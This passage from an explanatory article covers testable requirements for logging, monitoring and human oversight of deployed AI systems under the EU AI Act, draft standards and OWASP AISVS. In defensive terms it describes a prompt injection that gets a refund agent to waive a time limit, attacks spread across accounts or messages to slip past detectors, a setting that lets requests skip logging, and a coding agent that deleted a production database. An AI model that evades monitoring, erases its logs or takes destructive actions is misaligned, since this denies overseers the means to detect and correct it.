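# Testable requirements for monitoring, logging and human oversight of deployed AI systems

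## What makes a requirement testable, and who sets these requirements

Rules on monitoring, logging and human oversight apply to AI systems after release. They require a company to record what the system does, detect attacks and malfunctions, and ensure that a person can overrule the system or switch it off. Some of these rules are law, above all in the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Others come from standards bodies and associations of security engineers, and companies mostly follow them because a customer or an auditor asks. In either case, someone eventually has to decide whether a particular system complies, and a loosely worded rule gives that person little basis for deciding.

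artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, part of an annotated edition of the law, reproduces the Act's broad definition of an AI system, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes both a model that scores loan applications and an AI agent, which pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools. A tool call is a request by a model to run a function outside itself, for example to send an email or make a payment. A bank employee can review a loan score before it takes effect, but an agent's payment may leave the account before anyone has reviewed it.

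### The parts of a testable requirement

Consider the demand "the system shall be monitored". A company where someone opens a dashboard once a year could claim to meet it, and no assessor could prove the company wrong. Here is one way to rewrite the demand for a bank's customer-service assistant:

> Verify that, when the input filter blocks ten prompts sent by one customer account within five minutes, the monitoring service alerts the on-call security analyst within two minutes. It must do so in each of twenty trials, and the alert record must contain the account, the time and the filter rule.

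The new version has five parts that the old one lacked.

| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which component the assessor examines | The monitoring service of the live assistant |
| Condition | The circumstances the assessor must create or find | Ten blocked prompts from one account in five minutes |
| Observable result | What has to happen, in terms an outsider can see | An alert reaches the on-call analyst |
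| Threshold | How fast, how often or how accurately it has to happen | Within two minutes, in twenty trials out of twenty |
| Evidence | What the assessor keeps to support the verdict | The alert records and a timestamped script of the test prompts |

An assessor could run this test in an afternoon, and two assessors ought to reach the same verdict. But the threshold deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. If the alert fails at random in 14% of cases, the chance of twenty clean trials is 0.86 to the power of 20, or about 5%. Twenty successes therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, the assessor would need about 300 trials without a miss, assuming the trials are independent.

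A precise requirement can also miss cases that matter. An attacker who spreads the ten prompts over ten accounts never meets the condition, and neither does one whose prompts get past the filter, so the bank could pass every trial and still miss both attackers. The vague demand covered those cases in principle, but no one could enforce it. Every duty on monitoring, logging and oversight involves this trade-off between what a requirement covers and what an assessor can check, which good drafting can shift but not remove.

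An assessor can check some requirements without a live test, by inspecting the system or auditing its records. Inspection means reading the configuration or code to see whether a control exists. An audit means going through records to see whether people and machines behaved as required over some past period. Each method provides different evidence. For example, a configuration file can show that someone has switched an alert on, but the assessor needs a test to confirm that the alert arrives and an audit to find out whether anyone responded to past alerts.

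A published requirement can have a clear object and an observable result but still lack a threshold. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, includes this requirement in its catalogue for AI: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The object is the keys or tokens that an agent uses to identify itself to other systems, and the observable result is that new credentials replace old ones. The requirement sets no maximum interval, so a company passes whether its schedule is every hour or every five years. An assessor can check that the company follows its own schedule but has no basis in the text for calling that schedule too weak.

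### Monitoring, logging, anomaly detection and human oversight

Writers on AI governance often use these four terms loosely, sometimes as synonyms. Logging is the automatic recording of events, meaning any occurrences in or around the system that it has to record. Anomaly detection is the automatic flagging of behaviour that departs from a known normal or attack-free baseline. Monitoring is the wider activity of collecting and examining information about a running system, whether software or a person does the examining. Human oversight is people's ability to understand what the system is doing, to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it.

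Human oversight generally depends on monitoring, which in turn depends on logging. For example, if the log of an agent that issues refunds includes its replies to customers but not its tool calls, a detector using that log cannot flag a refund of 9,000 euros where 90 was normal. The supervisor then receives no alert and doesn't know to press the stop button, even if the button works and has passed an assessor's test. Testing any one of these controls in isolation therefore doesn't show that they will work together.

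Oversight also depends on logging, because no one can later establish that a review took place unless the log captures what the human reviewer saw and did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* mainly objects that current logs lack this record. The paper argues that they typically cover system-level events (inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors), while many consequential failures in work shared by people and AI systems come from other sources, such as confusion over roles or oversight that existed formally but that nobody exercised. It calls such logs insufficient for conformity in high-risk workflows. This reading is stronger than the Act's wording compels, because the Act requires logs to identify the human reviewer for only one type of system, remote biometric identification.

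### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has the greatest legal force of the relevant texts. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists uses such as employment decisions, education, credit, law enforcement and biometrics. Annex I covers AI in products such as toys and medical devices, which other EU safety laws already regulate. The Act divides these duties between the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it under its own authority.

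Five articles of the EU AI Act contain most of the relevant requirements. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to the monitoring that the provider and deployer each carry out.

*Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state, where it does no further harm. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

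Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if other law requires it, according to the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The central one, quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also use the system according to its instructions, monitor its operation, and keep logs themselves for six months. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide covers the logging duty. According to the Commission's page on *Article 26*, employers must tell workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system in the workplace.

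*Article 72* requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, to judge whether it still complies. Where relevant, the analysis must include the AI system's interaction with other AI systems. The provider must follow a written plan, and the Commission must issue guidance with a template for that plan by 2 September 2027.

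"Monitoring" thus covers both a deployer's day-to-day watch over one installation and a provider's tracking of a product across all its customers, partly with data those customers choose to pass on. An assessor who examines only the product as delivered will miss much of what the Act requires. The assessor may also miss oversight measures, because Article 14 lets a provider meet the oversight requirement with measures for the deployer to implement.

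The articles meet the five parts of a testable requirement unevenly, sometimes even within a single article. The general logging duty in Article 12 specifies an object but little else, so the reader must work out which events are "relevant" and how much detail to record. For remote biometric identification, the same article lists the minimum contents of the log, including the date and time at which each use began and ended, which an assessor can check in minutes. Article 14 is similarly uneven. For biometric identification, it requires two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, except where the law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. The number of people is easy to check. It is much less clear what an assessor should observe to conclude that an overseer "remains aware" of automation bias, and the Act offers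 no threshold for it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers more time to work this out by postponing the high-risk requirements. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley, the earlier dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. One reason given in the regulation's preamble is the delay in preparing the technical standards that were supposed to show providers how to comply.

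The requirements do not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date until its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Machinery is now handled separately. The Commission is to write matching requirements, including those on logs and post-market monitoring, into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

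The last qualification is that Article 72, which is in a different chapter from the other four articles, may already apply to some providers. *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in many of the regulated products. If that is right, those providers must already monitor continuous compliance with requirements that will not bind them for another two years. It is unclear what an authority could enforce in the meantime.

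The same regulation adds an annex that lists categories of AI technology so that member states can designate bodies to assess high-risk systems. The annex lists "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies that the other codes do not cover.

### Harmonised standards and where they stand

The AI Act leaves its technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them with experts from industry, society and academia. After a standard is published, the Commission reviews it against the Act and, if it finds that the text reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, so an authority that disagrees has to prove that the provider does not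 comply.

Following a standard is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance by other means. But a provider that does so has to defend its own interpretation of phrases like "relevant" events and "effectively overseen", instead of pointing to numbered clauses in a standard. Each harmonised standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the articles of the Act. In effect, the drafters of the standards decide many of the conditions and thresholds that the legislators left open.

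They are late. The Commission made its request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, and JTC 21 missed both that date and a later one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated on 21 October 2026. As of that update a single standard under the request had reached publication, EN 18286 on quality management systems, and the rest were still in development. (The timeline dates the publication to October, while Luxembourg's standards portal already had EN 18286 among published standards in July, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).)

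The two European standards that matter most for logging and human oversight, prEN 18229-1 and prEN 18229-3 respectively, are still drafts, as the prefix "prEN" indicates. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the logging draft reached Enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote, in spring 2026. Portail Qualité listed both drafts as under development in July, and the Parliament's October update shows no progress toward publication since then.

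ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, has come further. Smith explains that under the Vienna Agreement, in force since 1991, ISO and CEN avoid writing the same standard twice. ISO supplies the technical specification, and the European draft refers to it and adds the link to the Act. The final draft's abstract, in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use together with a risk management system. The international text reached final-draft stage by June 2026. In November the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, still listed the European version as a final draft. The page does not show whether ISO has issued its own edition. ISO/IEC 42105, a separate document with guidance on human oversight, was also in development in July.

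In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that AI standards under the Act could skip the final formal vote if the Enquiry ended positively, which may speed up publication. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. Comments from the Enquiry would then go into the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 would start work on immediately after the first was published. The first edition of such a standard may therefore contain faults that national experts have already pointed out, and a provider who followed it exactly would reproduce them.

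A company with an Annex III system still has little time. In the one year left until December 2027, JTC 21 has to finish the logging and oversight standards, the Commission has to review and cite them, and the company has to build what it needs to meet them.

### The OWASP verification standard

Security engineers have written their own requirements without waiting for the European committees. Version 1.0 of OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a free catalogue of 191 requirements for AI systems, and no law requires anyone to use it. Jim Manico founded the project and leads it with Otto Sulin, Rico Komenda and Russ Memisyazici. They modelled it on OWASP's older Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), which lists security checks for web applications. AISVS leaves out ordinary software security, such as protection against database injection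 attacks, so an assessor needs both catalogues.

Every AISVS requirement begins with the words "Verify that", according to the preface to a March 2026 draft, which a Japanese translation project hosts under the title *序文* ("Preface"). The AISVS project writes each requirement so that an assessor can confirm it objectively by testing, inspection or audit, and excludes "subjective or aspirational guidance". Most requirements are a single sentence. A companion wiki lists concrete audit steps, the evidence to collect and the attacks that each control addresses, with notes on how mature the available tools are. Evidence, one of the five parts of a testable requirement, therefore tends to be outside the standard itself.

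The 12 chapters cover a system from its training data, through input validation, access control and the model supply chain, to its behaviour in operation. The chapters most relevant to deployed systems are Chapter 9, on orchestration and agents, and Chapter 12, on monitoring, logging and anomaly detection.

Each requirement also has a verification level. Level 1 contains baseline controls for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most production systems. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other settings where sophisticated attackers are likely. Organisations choose a target level based on their risks, so their claim to "meet AISVS" means little unless they name the level.

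A contract that cites an OWASP requirement should name the version. OWASP locks each release, but identifiers can change from one release to the next. The monitoring chapter was Chapter 13 in the March 2026 draft but is Chapter 12 in version 1.0, so a contract that cites "Chapter 13" from the draft now refers to a chapter that doesn't exist in version 1.0. The project recommends the form v1.0-C9.4.3, which gives the version, chapter, section and requirement. Work on version 1.01 is already under way.

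OWASP states on the AISVS front page that the standard is "not a governance framework". It leaves governance to other documents and supplies technical controls that those documents can refer to. This division is sensible for a security catalogue, but human oversight involves both technical controls and governance. It depends on whether a stop command halts an agent, and also on whether the organisation gives the person holding the command the training, time and authority to use it.

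OWASP has had some difficulty deciding where oversight belongs. An early draft had 13 chapters, the last of them "Human Oversight and Trust". By March 2026 OWASP had added a fourteenth, on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, and oversight was still last. Version 1.0 has neither the oversight chapter nor the privacy chapter that was next to it in both drafts. OWASP gives no reason in the repository. Even if the leaders considered oversight to be governance, the disclaimer about governance cannot alone explain the removal, because the March draft had the same disclaimer and still included the oversight chapter.

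According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a commentary for the assurance company LRQA, the chapter on agents still covers human approval for high-impact actions and kill-switch mechanisms. This placement is reasonable, since unapproved actions do damage fastest when agents take them. But a model that scores loan applicants calls no tools, and an assessor would not naturally look for its oversight requirements under "Orchestration & Agentic Security". Article 14 of the AI Act will nevertheless apply to it in full.

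### Management systems and other security frameworks

OWASP leaves governance to other standards, the best known of which is ISO/IEC 42001. It specifies how an organisation should set up and continually improve an AI management system, and it became a European standard in March 2026 (Standards.ie, *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, 2026). Certification covers the organisation's processes, so it cannot show that a given agent stops on command. It is also not a substitute for complying with the AI Act, because the European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management that the Act requires. The Commission instead asked for a separate standard, which became EN 18286.

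ETSI EN 304 223, from the European telecommunications standards body, sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems across their life cycle. It is separate from the standards that JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed control overlays for AI in August 2025. An overlay adapts controls from NIST's general security catalogue, SP 800-53, to a particular kind of use. The proposal included overlays for single agents and for several agents working together.

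## What the log must record

A log of everything that happens inside an AI system would be too large to search and full of personal data, so someone has to choose what to record. AISVS lists the information that log entries should contain, regardless of what kind of organisation owns the system. The logging standards, prEN 18229-1 in Europe and ISO/IEC 24970 internationally, leave more of the choice to the provider, who has to analyse the system's risks, decide from that which events to log, and justify the decision.

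### Deriving the events from risk

Under the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that went out for a vote in November 2025, the provider decides which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to log, and it must consider risk in each decision. For example, if the provider of a loan-scoring model identifies applicants unlike anyone in the training data as a risk, it needs a way to detect them, a criterion for how unusual an applicant must be to count as relevant, and a log entry for those who meet it.

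Providers can start from a list of events that trigger a log entry. Some occur in ordinary operation, such as software errors, outlier inputs, possible attacks, and user requests and their outcomes. Others occur when automated monitoring detects unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain, or drift (a change in the system's behaviour over time). Human interventions and audits also trigger entries.

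An assessor cannot tell from this list whether a provider chose well. The technical documentation is more useful, because there the provider must explain and justify its criteria for relevance and for logging, the accuracy of its timestamps, and any limits due to privacy or storage. The assessor can take a risk from the provider's own analysis, ask which event corresponds to it, cause that event and look for the entry. This test covers only the risks that the provider thought of. The drafters acknowledge in their introduction that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running".

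The draft is surprisingly loose about what a log entry must contain. Clause 6 says that entries about events "should be timestamped", which in standards is a recommendation, since requirements use "shall". It also says an entry "can include" source identifiers, event codes and severity labels. Clause 8 is firmer, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by VDE, the German electrical engineering association. The clause covers timestamps, component identifiers, error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks, recovery steps and, where privacy permits, user IDs. However, clause 8 lists required and recommended information separately, and the summary merges them, so it doesn't show which items are required. The final draft of 2026 may also have changed the wording.

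### The event classes in prEN 18229-1

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, sorts events into five classes by the purpose they serve under the AI Act (clause 5.5). The last column below illustrates the classes with hypothetical examples for a system that ranks job applicants. These examples do not come from the draft.

| Clause | Purpose of the events | Possible event |
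|---|---|---|
| 5.5.2 | Analysing hazardous situations that can be relevant to "AI systems presenting a risk" | No applicant over 55 reaches the shortlist in 200 consecutive rankings |
| 5.5.3 | Analysing other hazardous situations, including those that can endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | The software fails to read part of a CV and ranks the applicant anyway |
| 5.5.4 | Spotting potential substantial modifications | The provider installs a retrained model |
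| 5.5.5 | Post-market monitoring by the provider | A recruiter overrules a ranking |
| 5.5.6 | Helping the deployer monitor operation | An employer submits a type of job that the instructions exclude |

The first two classes overlap because both titles refer to AI systems presenting a risk, a term from Article 79 of the Act. The overlap matters little as long as the log records the event.

The class on modifications may cause more trouble. A substantial modification is, roughly, a change after release that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The provider may then need to have the system reassessed. This gives providers a financial reason to define these events narrowly, so an assessor should check the definition against a list of actual changes, such as the software's release history.

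The draft also has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, which is useful because nobody knows at the outset which ones will matter. A provider cannot work from this draft alone, because it lists ISO/IEC 24970, the draft risk management standard prEN 18228 and the quality management standard EN 18286 as normative references. Some or all of their content therefore counts as part of the draft's requirements. If prEN 18228 changes before publication, providers may have to revise the event lists they derived from it.

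Remote biometric identification, for example matching faces in a station against a police database, has its own clause with four further kinds of record:

- the period of each use
- the reference database
- the input data
- the people who took part in reviewing the result

This is the closest the European draft comes to a fixed list, because the Act itself prescribes these minimum contents. VDE notes that the duty to record input data covers input that led to a match. An investigator can therefore re-examine a false match, but if the system failed to recognise someone, the minimum log need not contain the image. The benefit is that the faces of most passers-by stay out of the log.

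### The AISVS requirements

OWASP's list is more concrete, though its logging chapter changed a lot in the months before version 1.0. The wording of the first four rows below comes from a March 2026 draft, *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*. The other rows come from a June 2026 change by Rico Komenda, *feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12*, which moved 12 logging requirements from six other chapters into the monitoring chapter so that implementers could find them in one place.

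| What the log should contain | Identifier | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Request metadata, such as time, user, session, model version, token count, input hash and safety-filter outcome | March draft, 13.1.1 | 1 |
| Policy decisions and safety-filter actions, in enough detail for an audit | March draft, 13.1.5 | 2 |
| Model identifier, provider name, operation type and token usage, in a common structure | March draft, 13.1.7 | 2 |
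| Full prompts and responses, only after a security-relevant event or with consent and a legal basis | March draft, 13.1.8 | 2 |
| Screening results with the classifier's confidence score | June change, 12.1.7 | Not given |
| Exact identifier of a model that an outside provider hosts | June change, 12.1.8 | Not given |
| Retrieval events, when the system fetches documents to base an answer on | June change, 12.1.9 | Not given |
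| An agent's identity, scope, authorisation decisions, tool parameters and outcomes | June change, 12.6.5 | Not given |
| Kill-switch activations and override commands | June change, 12.6.6 | Not given |
| Origin of training datasets, and labelling activity | June change, 12.7.1 and 12.7.2 | 1 |
| Changes to models | June change, 12.7.3 | 2 |
| Versions of training datasets | June change, 12.7.5 | 3 |

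A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and providers usually bill by the token. Komenda's description gives levels only for the new section on training data and model changes, so people writing a contract should take the other levels from the released standard.

It should take the wording from there too. The March draft's section on requests and responses had eight requirements, but the requirements added in June were numbered 7 to 9, so OWASP must have deleted or merged at least two of the original eight in between. The June change also freed the number C9.4.3, previously used for the requirement for agent audit records, and version 1.0 uses it for the requirement on rotating credentials.

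The March draft also introduces its list of request metadata with "e.g.", so an assessor could hardly fail a system for omitting one item, such as the confidence score. Only the requirement for a common structure sets out what an entry must include "at minimum", and its four items do not include the time or the user. A company could therefore meet that requirement and still not know who sent a request. This is why it helps to work backwards from the questions an investigator will ask.

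### A refund, record by record

For example, an online shop might use a customer-service AI agent that can look up policies and issue refunds. A customer asks for a refund on a 480-euro camera 41 days after delivery. The agent retrieves the refund policy, concludes that the customer qualifies and calls a payment tool, which sends the money. But the shop allows refunds only within 30 days. A month later, an auditor wants to know what went wrong. The interaction should have produced seven records.

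| Event | Contents of the record |
|---|---|
| 1. The request arrives | Customer C-204, session S-81, input hash, model identifier, system prompt version 12 |
| 2. A safety filter screens it | Filter version, attack score 0.03, decision "allow" |
| 3. The agent retrieves the policy | "Refund policy", source system, version 6 |
| 4. The agent requests a payment | Agent identity, tool "issue_refund", order 5530, 480 euros, call number T-9 |
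| 5. The shop's software checks permission | Rule "no approval needed up to 500 euros", decision "allow" |
| 6. The payment tool responds | Call number T-9, status "paid", payment reference |
| 7. The agent replies to the customer | Output hash, output filter decision, token count |

The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to the model. Each record also has a timestamp and a trace identifier, a number that all seven records share.

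The third record shows that the agent received version 6 of the policy, which allowed refunds for 60 days. The shop had since issued version 7, with the 30-day limit, but nobody had updated the agent's document index. The agent applied the policy it received correctly, so the shop needs to fix the index. Removing the fields one at a time shows that each one lets the shop answer a question like this.

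| Field removed | Question the investigator can no longer answer |
|---|---|
| Trace identifier | Which of the forty conversations under way led to this payment? |
| Customer identifier | Did the person who asked for the refund own the order? |
| Model identifier | Did the errors begin when the provider replaced the model? |
| System prompt version | Which instructions applied that day? |
| Filter decision | Did the filter pass the message, or did it never run? |
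| Policy version | Did the agent misread the current policy or follow an old one? |
| Tool parameters | Did the agent request 480 euros, or did the payment system alter the amount? |
| Authorisation decision | Did a rule allow the payment, or did the call bypass the check? |
| Outcome | Did the money leave the account? |
| Timestamps | Did the permission check come before the payment? |

If the log had not recorded the policy version, the shop might well have blamed the model and replaced it, and the new model would have made the same mistake. Recording outcomes matters most when something fails halfway. If the payment tool times out and the agent tries again, the log shows two requests to pay 480 euros each, and without outcomes the investigator cannot tell whether the shop paid once, twice or not at all.

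Judging by the June change, the AISVS list covers nearly all of this, though "retrieval events" does not specify whether the record must include the document's version. *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, from the software blog Barking Iguana, is more specific and says a reviewer will want to know each document's source system, indexed version and classification. Under the ISO draft, the request and its outcome are both triggers, but stored data is only one of the sources a log "can include". A provider whose risk analysis never mentioned outdated policies could therefore omit the version and still justify its list.

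Some of the evidence lies outside the conversation. Suppose an administrator had raised the automatic refund limit from 100 to 500 euros the evening before. The fifth record shows the rule that applied, but not who changed it. Barking Iguana makes this point about assistants that run on Amazon's cloud service, where someone can turn off a privacy filter through Amazon's interface and leave no trace in the application's log. An investigator also needs the configuration log, and the two logs' clocks must agree closely enough to put the entries in order.

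The seven records also leave out why the agent decided as it did. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a trade-press guide for security managers, recommends recording the model's reasoning. Any reasoning the model writes out can suggest where to look, but the policy version is better evidence because the written reasoning is another output of the model and may not describe what determined the decision.

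### Full content or metadata only

None of the seven records contains what the customer wrote. This hardly matters in the case of the outdated policy, but it would matter if the customer had pasted in a fake note from the shop's manager instructing the agent to waive the time limit. Such a note is a prompt injection, text that an attacker plants so that the model treats it as an instruction. If the filter gave the note a score of 0.03, the log would show an ordinary request followed by a payment.

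The input hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text of the input, and the same text always gives the same fingerprint. If the customer later produces a message, the investigator can use the hash to check whether it is exactly the one they sent, but cannot read the original message from the hash. The hash also does not fully protect privacy, because anyone with access to the log can hash likely short messages and see which one matches.

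Investigation is a strong reason to log full content. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* advises customers to capture prompts, completions, token usage and content-filter results, and to store them in a dedicated workspace with access controls. An agent risk framework in AI company LatticeFlow's online atlas includes a control to log all model inputs and outputs for regular review. With the full text, an investigator can replay an attack, see which sentence changed the agent's behaviour, and search old conversations for the same technique. Searching old conversations is especially valuable because security teams often learn to recognise an attack only after it has worked.

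The case against logging full conversations is that customers tell a service agent things they would never expect a developer to read, such as an illness that explains a late return, or a password they pasted by mistake. A full log creates a second copy of all this, often with more readers than the original. *LLM logging*, GitLab's instructions to its own developers, forbids logging user inputs and complete prompts containing user data unless someone has explicitly permitted it. A separate setting controls whether sensitive data is logged. In March, AISVS's Level 1 requirement also excluded prompt and response content by default. Another Level 1 requirement is to mask personal data and credentials automatically before logging.

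Both sides are worried about real security failures. OWASP's list of the top ten web application risks includes *A09:2021* (2021), which covers both leaving security-relevant information out of logs and putting sensitive information into them. A company that fixes one of these problems carelessly can easily cause the other.

The distinction between content and metadata is also unclear for agents. The refund tool's parameters are an order number and an amount, which are fairly harmless, but if the agent sends emails, the parameters include the whole message. A log that records every tool parameter would then contain text that the rule on prompts and responses was meant to exclude. *2. Input threats*, a page of OWASP's separate guide to AI security, suggests hashing or summarising logged arguments where legal or privacy constraints require it, which would partly solve the problem. For payments,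 it would make sense to keep the amount and recipient in plain text and hash any free-text message.

### Recording content when something looks wrong

The March draft of AISVS included a compromise at Level 2. A company logs full content only when it detects a security-relevant event, such as a filter trigger or an anomaly, or when it has the user's explicit consent and a documented legal basis. This keeps most customers' full content out of the log while preserving the text of detected attacks.

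Saving a conversation's text only when a detector flags it leaves the company without the text of the attacks the detector misses. Suppose a hypothetical service has 100,000 conversations a month, 50 of them attacks, and its detector catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations. The service saves the text of 40 attacks and about 500 harmless conversations. It has only metadata for the other 10 attacks, which it most needs to study because they got through. This approach does protect privacy, but unevenly, since over 90% of the saved conversations belong to customers who did nothing wrong.

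An attacker may spread an attack over a dozen messages that each look innocent, and the March draft has a Level 3 requirement for detecting this pattern. When the detector responds to the twelfth message, the system must still have the first eleven. It therefore needs a temporary buffer that holds each conversation until the detector has finished and then discards it. The requirement does not settle how long a company can keep such a buffer before it is in effect a log of full content.

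The compromise also works better for security than for the AI Act. An agent that applies an outdated policy, or a ranking system that marks down older applicants, may fail badly without any attack for a security detector to detect. A high-risk system would need broader triggers, including some from the ISO draft, such as signs of bias and interventions by a human overseer. Complaints from the people affected would also be a sensible trigger, although they often arrive after the buffered data is gone.

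A company could also save a small random sample of conversations, with consent or another legal basis. A 1% sample would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of the 10 missed attacks in a given month, and would probably miss any particular incident. Over a year or two, though, it can reveal common failures that the detector never flags, which no trigger-based scheme can do.

An assessor should find out who can switch off a company's logging rule, whichever rule it chooses. The network company Cloudflare offers a gateway through which applications send requests to AI models. One setting on a request makes metadata-only logging easy by dropping the prompt and response bodies and keeping the token counts, model, provider, status, cost and duration. A separate setting controls whether the request is logged at all, so an application that can use it freely, or an attacker who has taken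 over that application, could send requests that leave no entry in that log.

### How long to keep it, and in what form

Among these texts, only the AI Act gives a figure for how long logs must be kept, with a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. The March draft of AISVS called for an "appropriate" retention policy at Level 1, which lets each company set its own period. According to VDE, the ISO draft reserves long-term storage for logs that law or regulation requires.

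Keeping logs for six months, the legal minimum, can be too short for an investigation. The security company ImmuniWeb cites the Ponemon Institute's 2017 finding that companies took 191 days on average to identify a data breach. Six months is at most 184 days, so a company that deletes entries at the legal minimum would have lost those from the first week of an average breach by the time it noticed. The figure is old and concerns ordinary IT systems, but there is little reason to expect people to notice an agent's subtle errors much faster.

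EU data protection law does not allow a company to keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so the company cannot simply keep everything for longer. It can instead set a period for each kind of record. The online shop might keep the seven refund records for two years, in case of disputes, and any saved conversation text for 60 days unless an investigation is open. For a high-risk system, the company would have to check that no shorter period applies to a log that the Act requires it to keep for at least six months.

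When a company uses models from several providers, one product may call a field "model" and another may call it "engine_id", so an investigator has to match the names before searching. A schema prevents this by fixing the names and formats of the fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, has conventions for generative AI with names such as gen_ai.request.model and gen_ai.usage.input_tokens. *Structured Logging*, from the anonymous security reference iasecref, lists OpenTelemetry as one way to produce structured logs of prompts, decisions, agent actions and data access. The four items in AISVS's minimum structure correspond closely to fields in OpenTelemetry's conventions, so a company that adopts the conventions has probably met most of that requirement.

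ISO/IEC 24970 is looser, because its sample information model is in an informative annex, which nobody has to follow. A provider can therefore comply with the standard using a log format that no common tool can read. In practice, the more likely problem is a log that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions perfectly but lacks the policy version, because a schema fixes a field's name but does not guarantee that the software fills it in.

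### Testing whether the log is complete

An assessor who reads only the log cannot see what is missing from it. OWASP's *A09:2021* says that logging is challenging to test, and that assessors often rely on interviews or ask whether the company detected attacks during a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in. ImmuniWeb recommends such a test and treats the logging as inadequate if the company cannot afterwards detect what the tester did. The test is useful, but a failure does not show whether the log omitted the attack or recorded it in full and nobody looked. The test also covers only hostile events, and the camera refund was not hostile.

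A better test compares the log with a record that the logging software did not produce. For the refund agent, it could run as follows:

1. The assessor writes a script of interactions that covers every type of event the log should contain. It includes ordinary refunds, blocked prompts, refused payments, a payment tool that times out, a policy update and a human override.
2. The assessor runs the script against a test copy of the live system, connected to a dummy payment service. The test program saves every message with its time, and the payment service and document store keep their own lists of what they received.
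3. A program matches these independent records with the log in both directions. It reports events with no entry, entries with no event, and fields whose values disagree.
4. Someone who has not seen the script receives only the log and tries to answer the questions from the refund example.

A high overall score can hide the fact that the log omits one type of event entirely. Suppose the independent records contain 1,340 events and the log has correct entries for 1,322 of them, a score of 98.7%. If the 18 missing events are all the refused payments in the script, an investigator using the log would never see an attacker probing the payment limit. The assessor should therefore set a pass mark and report a result for each type of event.

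The same run can test whether the log records too much. The assessor puts a made-up card number and an invented medical condition into some of the harmless messages, then searches the whole log for them, including error messages and tool parameters. Under a metadata-only rule, neither should appear. If the company records content after security events, the assessor adds attacks that the detector is known to miss and notes which of the questions still cannot be answered. To check retention, the assessor separately asks for an entry almost six months old and one past its deletion date. A newly launched system has neither, so the assessor can inspect only the retention settings.

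The script covers only what its author thought of, and a test copy may have different logging settings from the live system. The shop can also check the live log each month by comparing the agent's logged tool calls with its payment provider's statement. If a refund on the statement has no matching call, either the agent made it and the call wasn't logged, or it came from somewhere else. Retrievals are harder to check, because the shop has nothing to compare the log with unless the document store keeps its own access record.

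## Protecting the log against alteration and loss

When a refund is missing from the shop's log, someone may have removed the entry after the software recorded it. An intruder who takes over the server can erase the traces of the break-in, and an administrator who raised the refund limit by mistake can edit the entry that shows it. An AI agent that can run commands on the machine holding the log can also destroy its own record, even without intending to hide anything. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) cites the case of a coding agent that deleted a production database, which would also have destroyed the agent's log if it had been stored there.

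### What the requirements ask for

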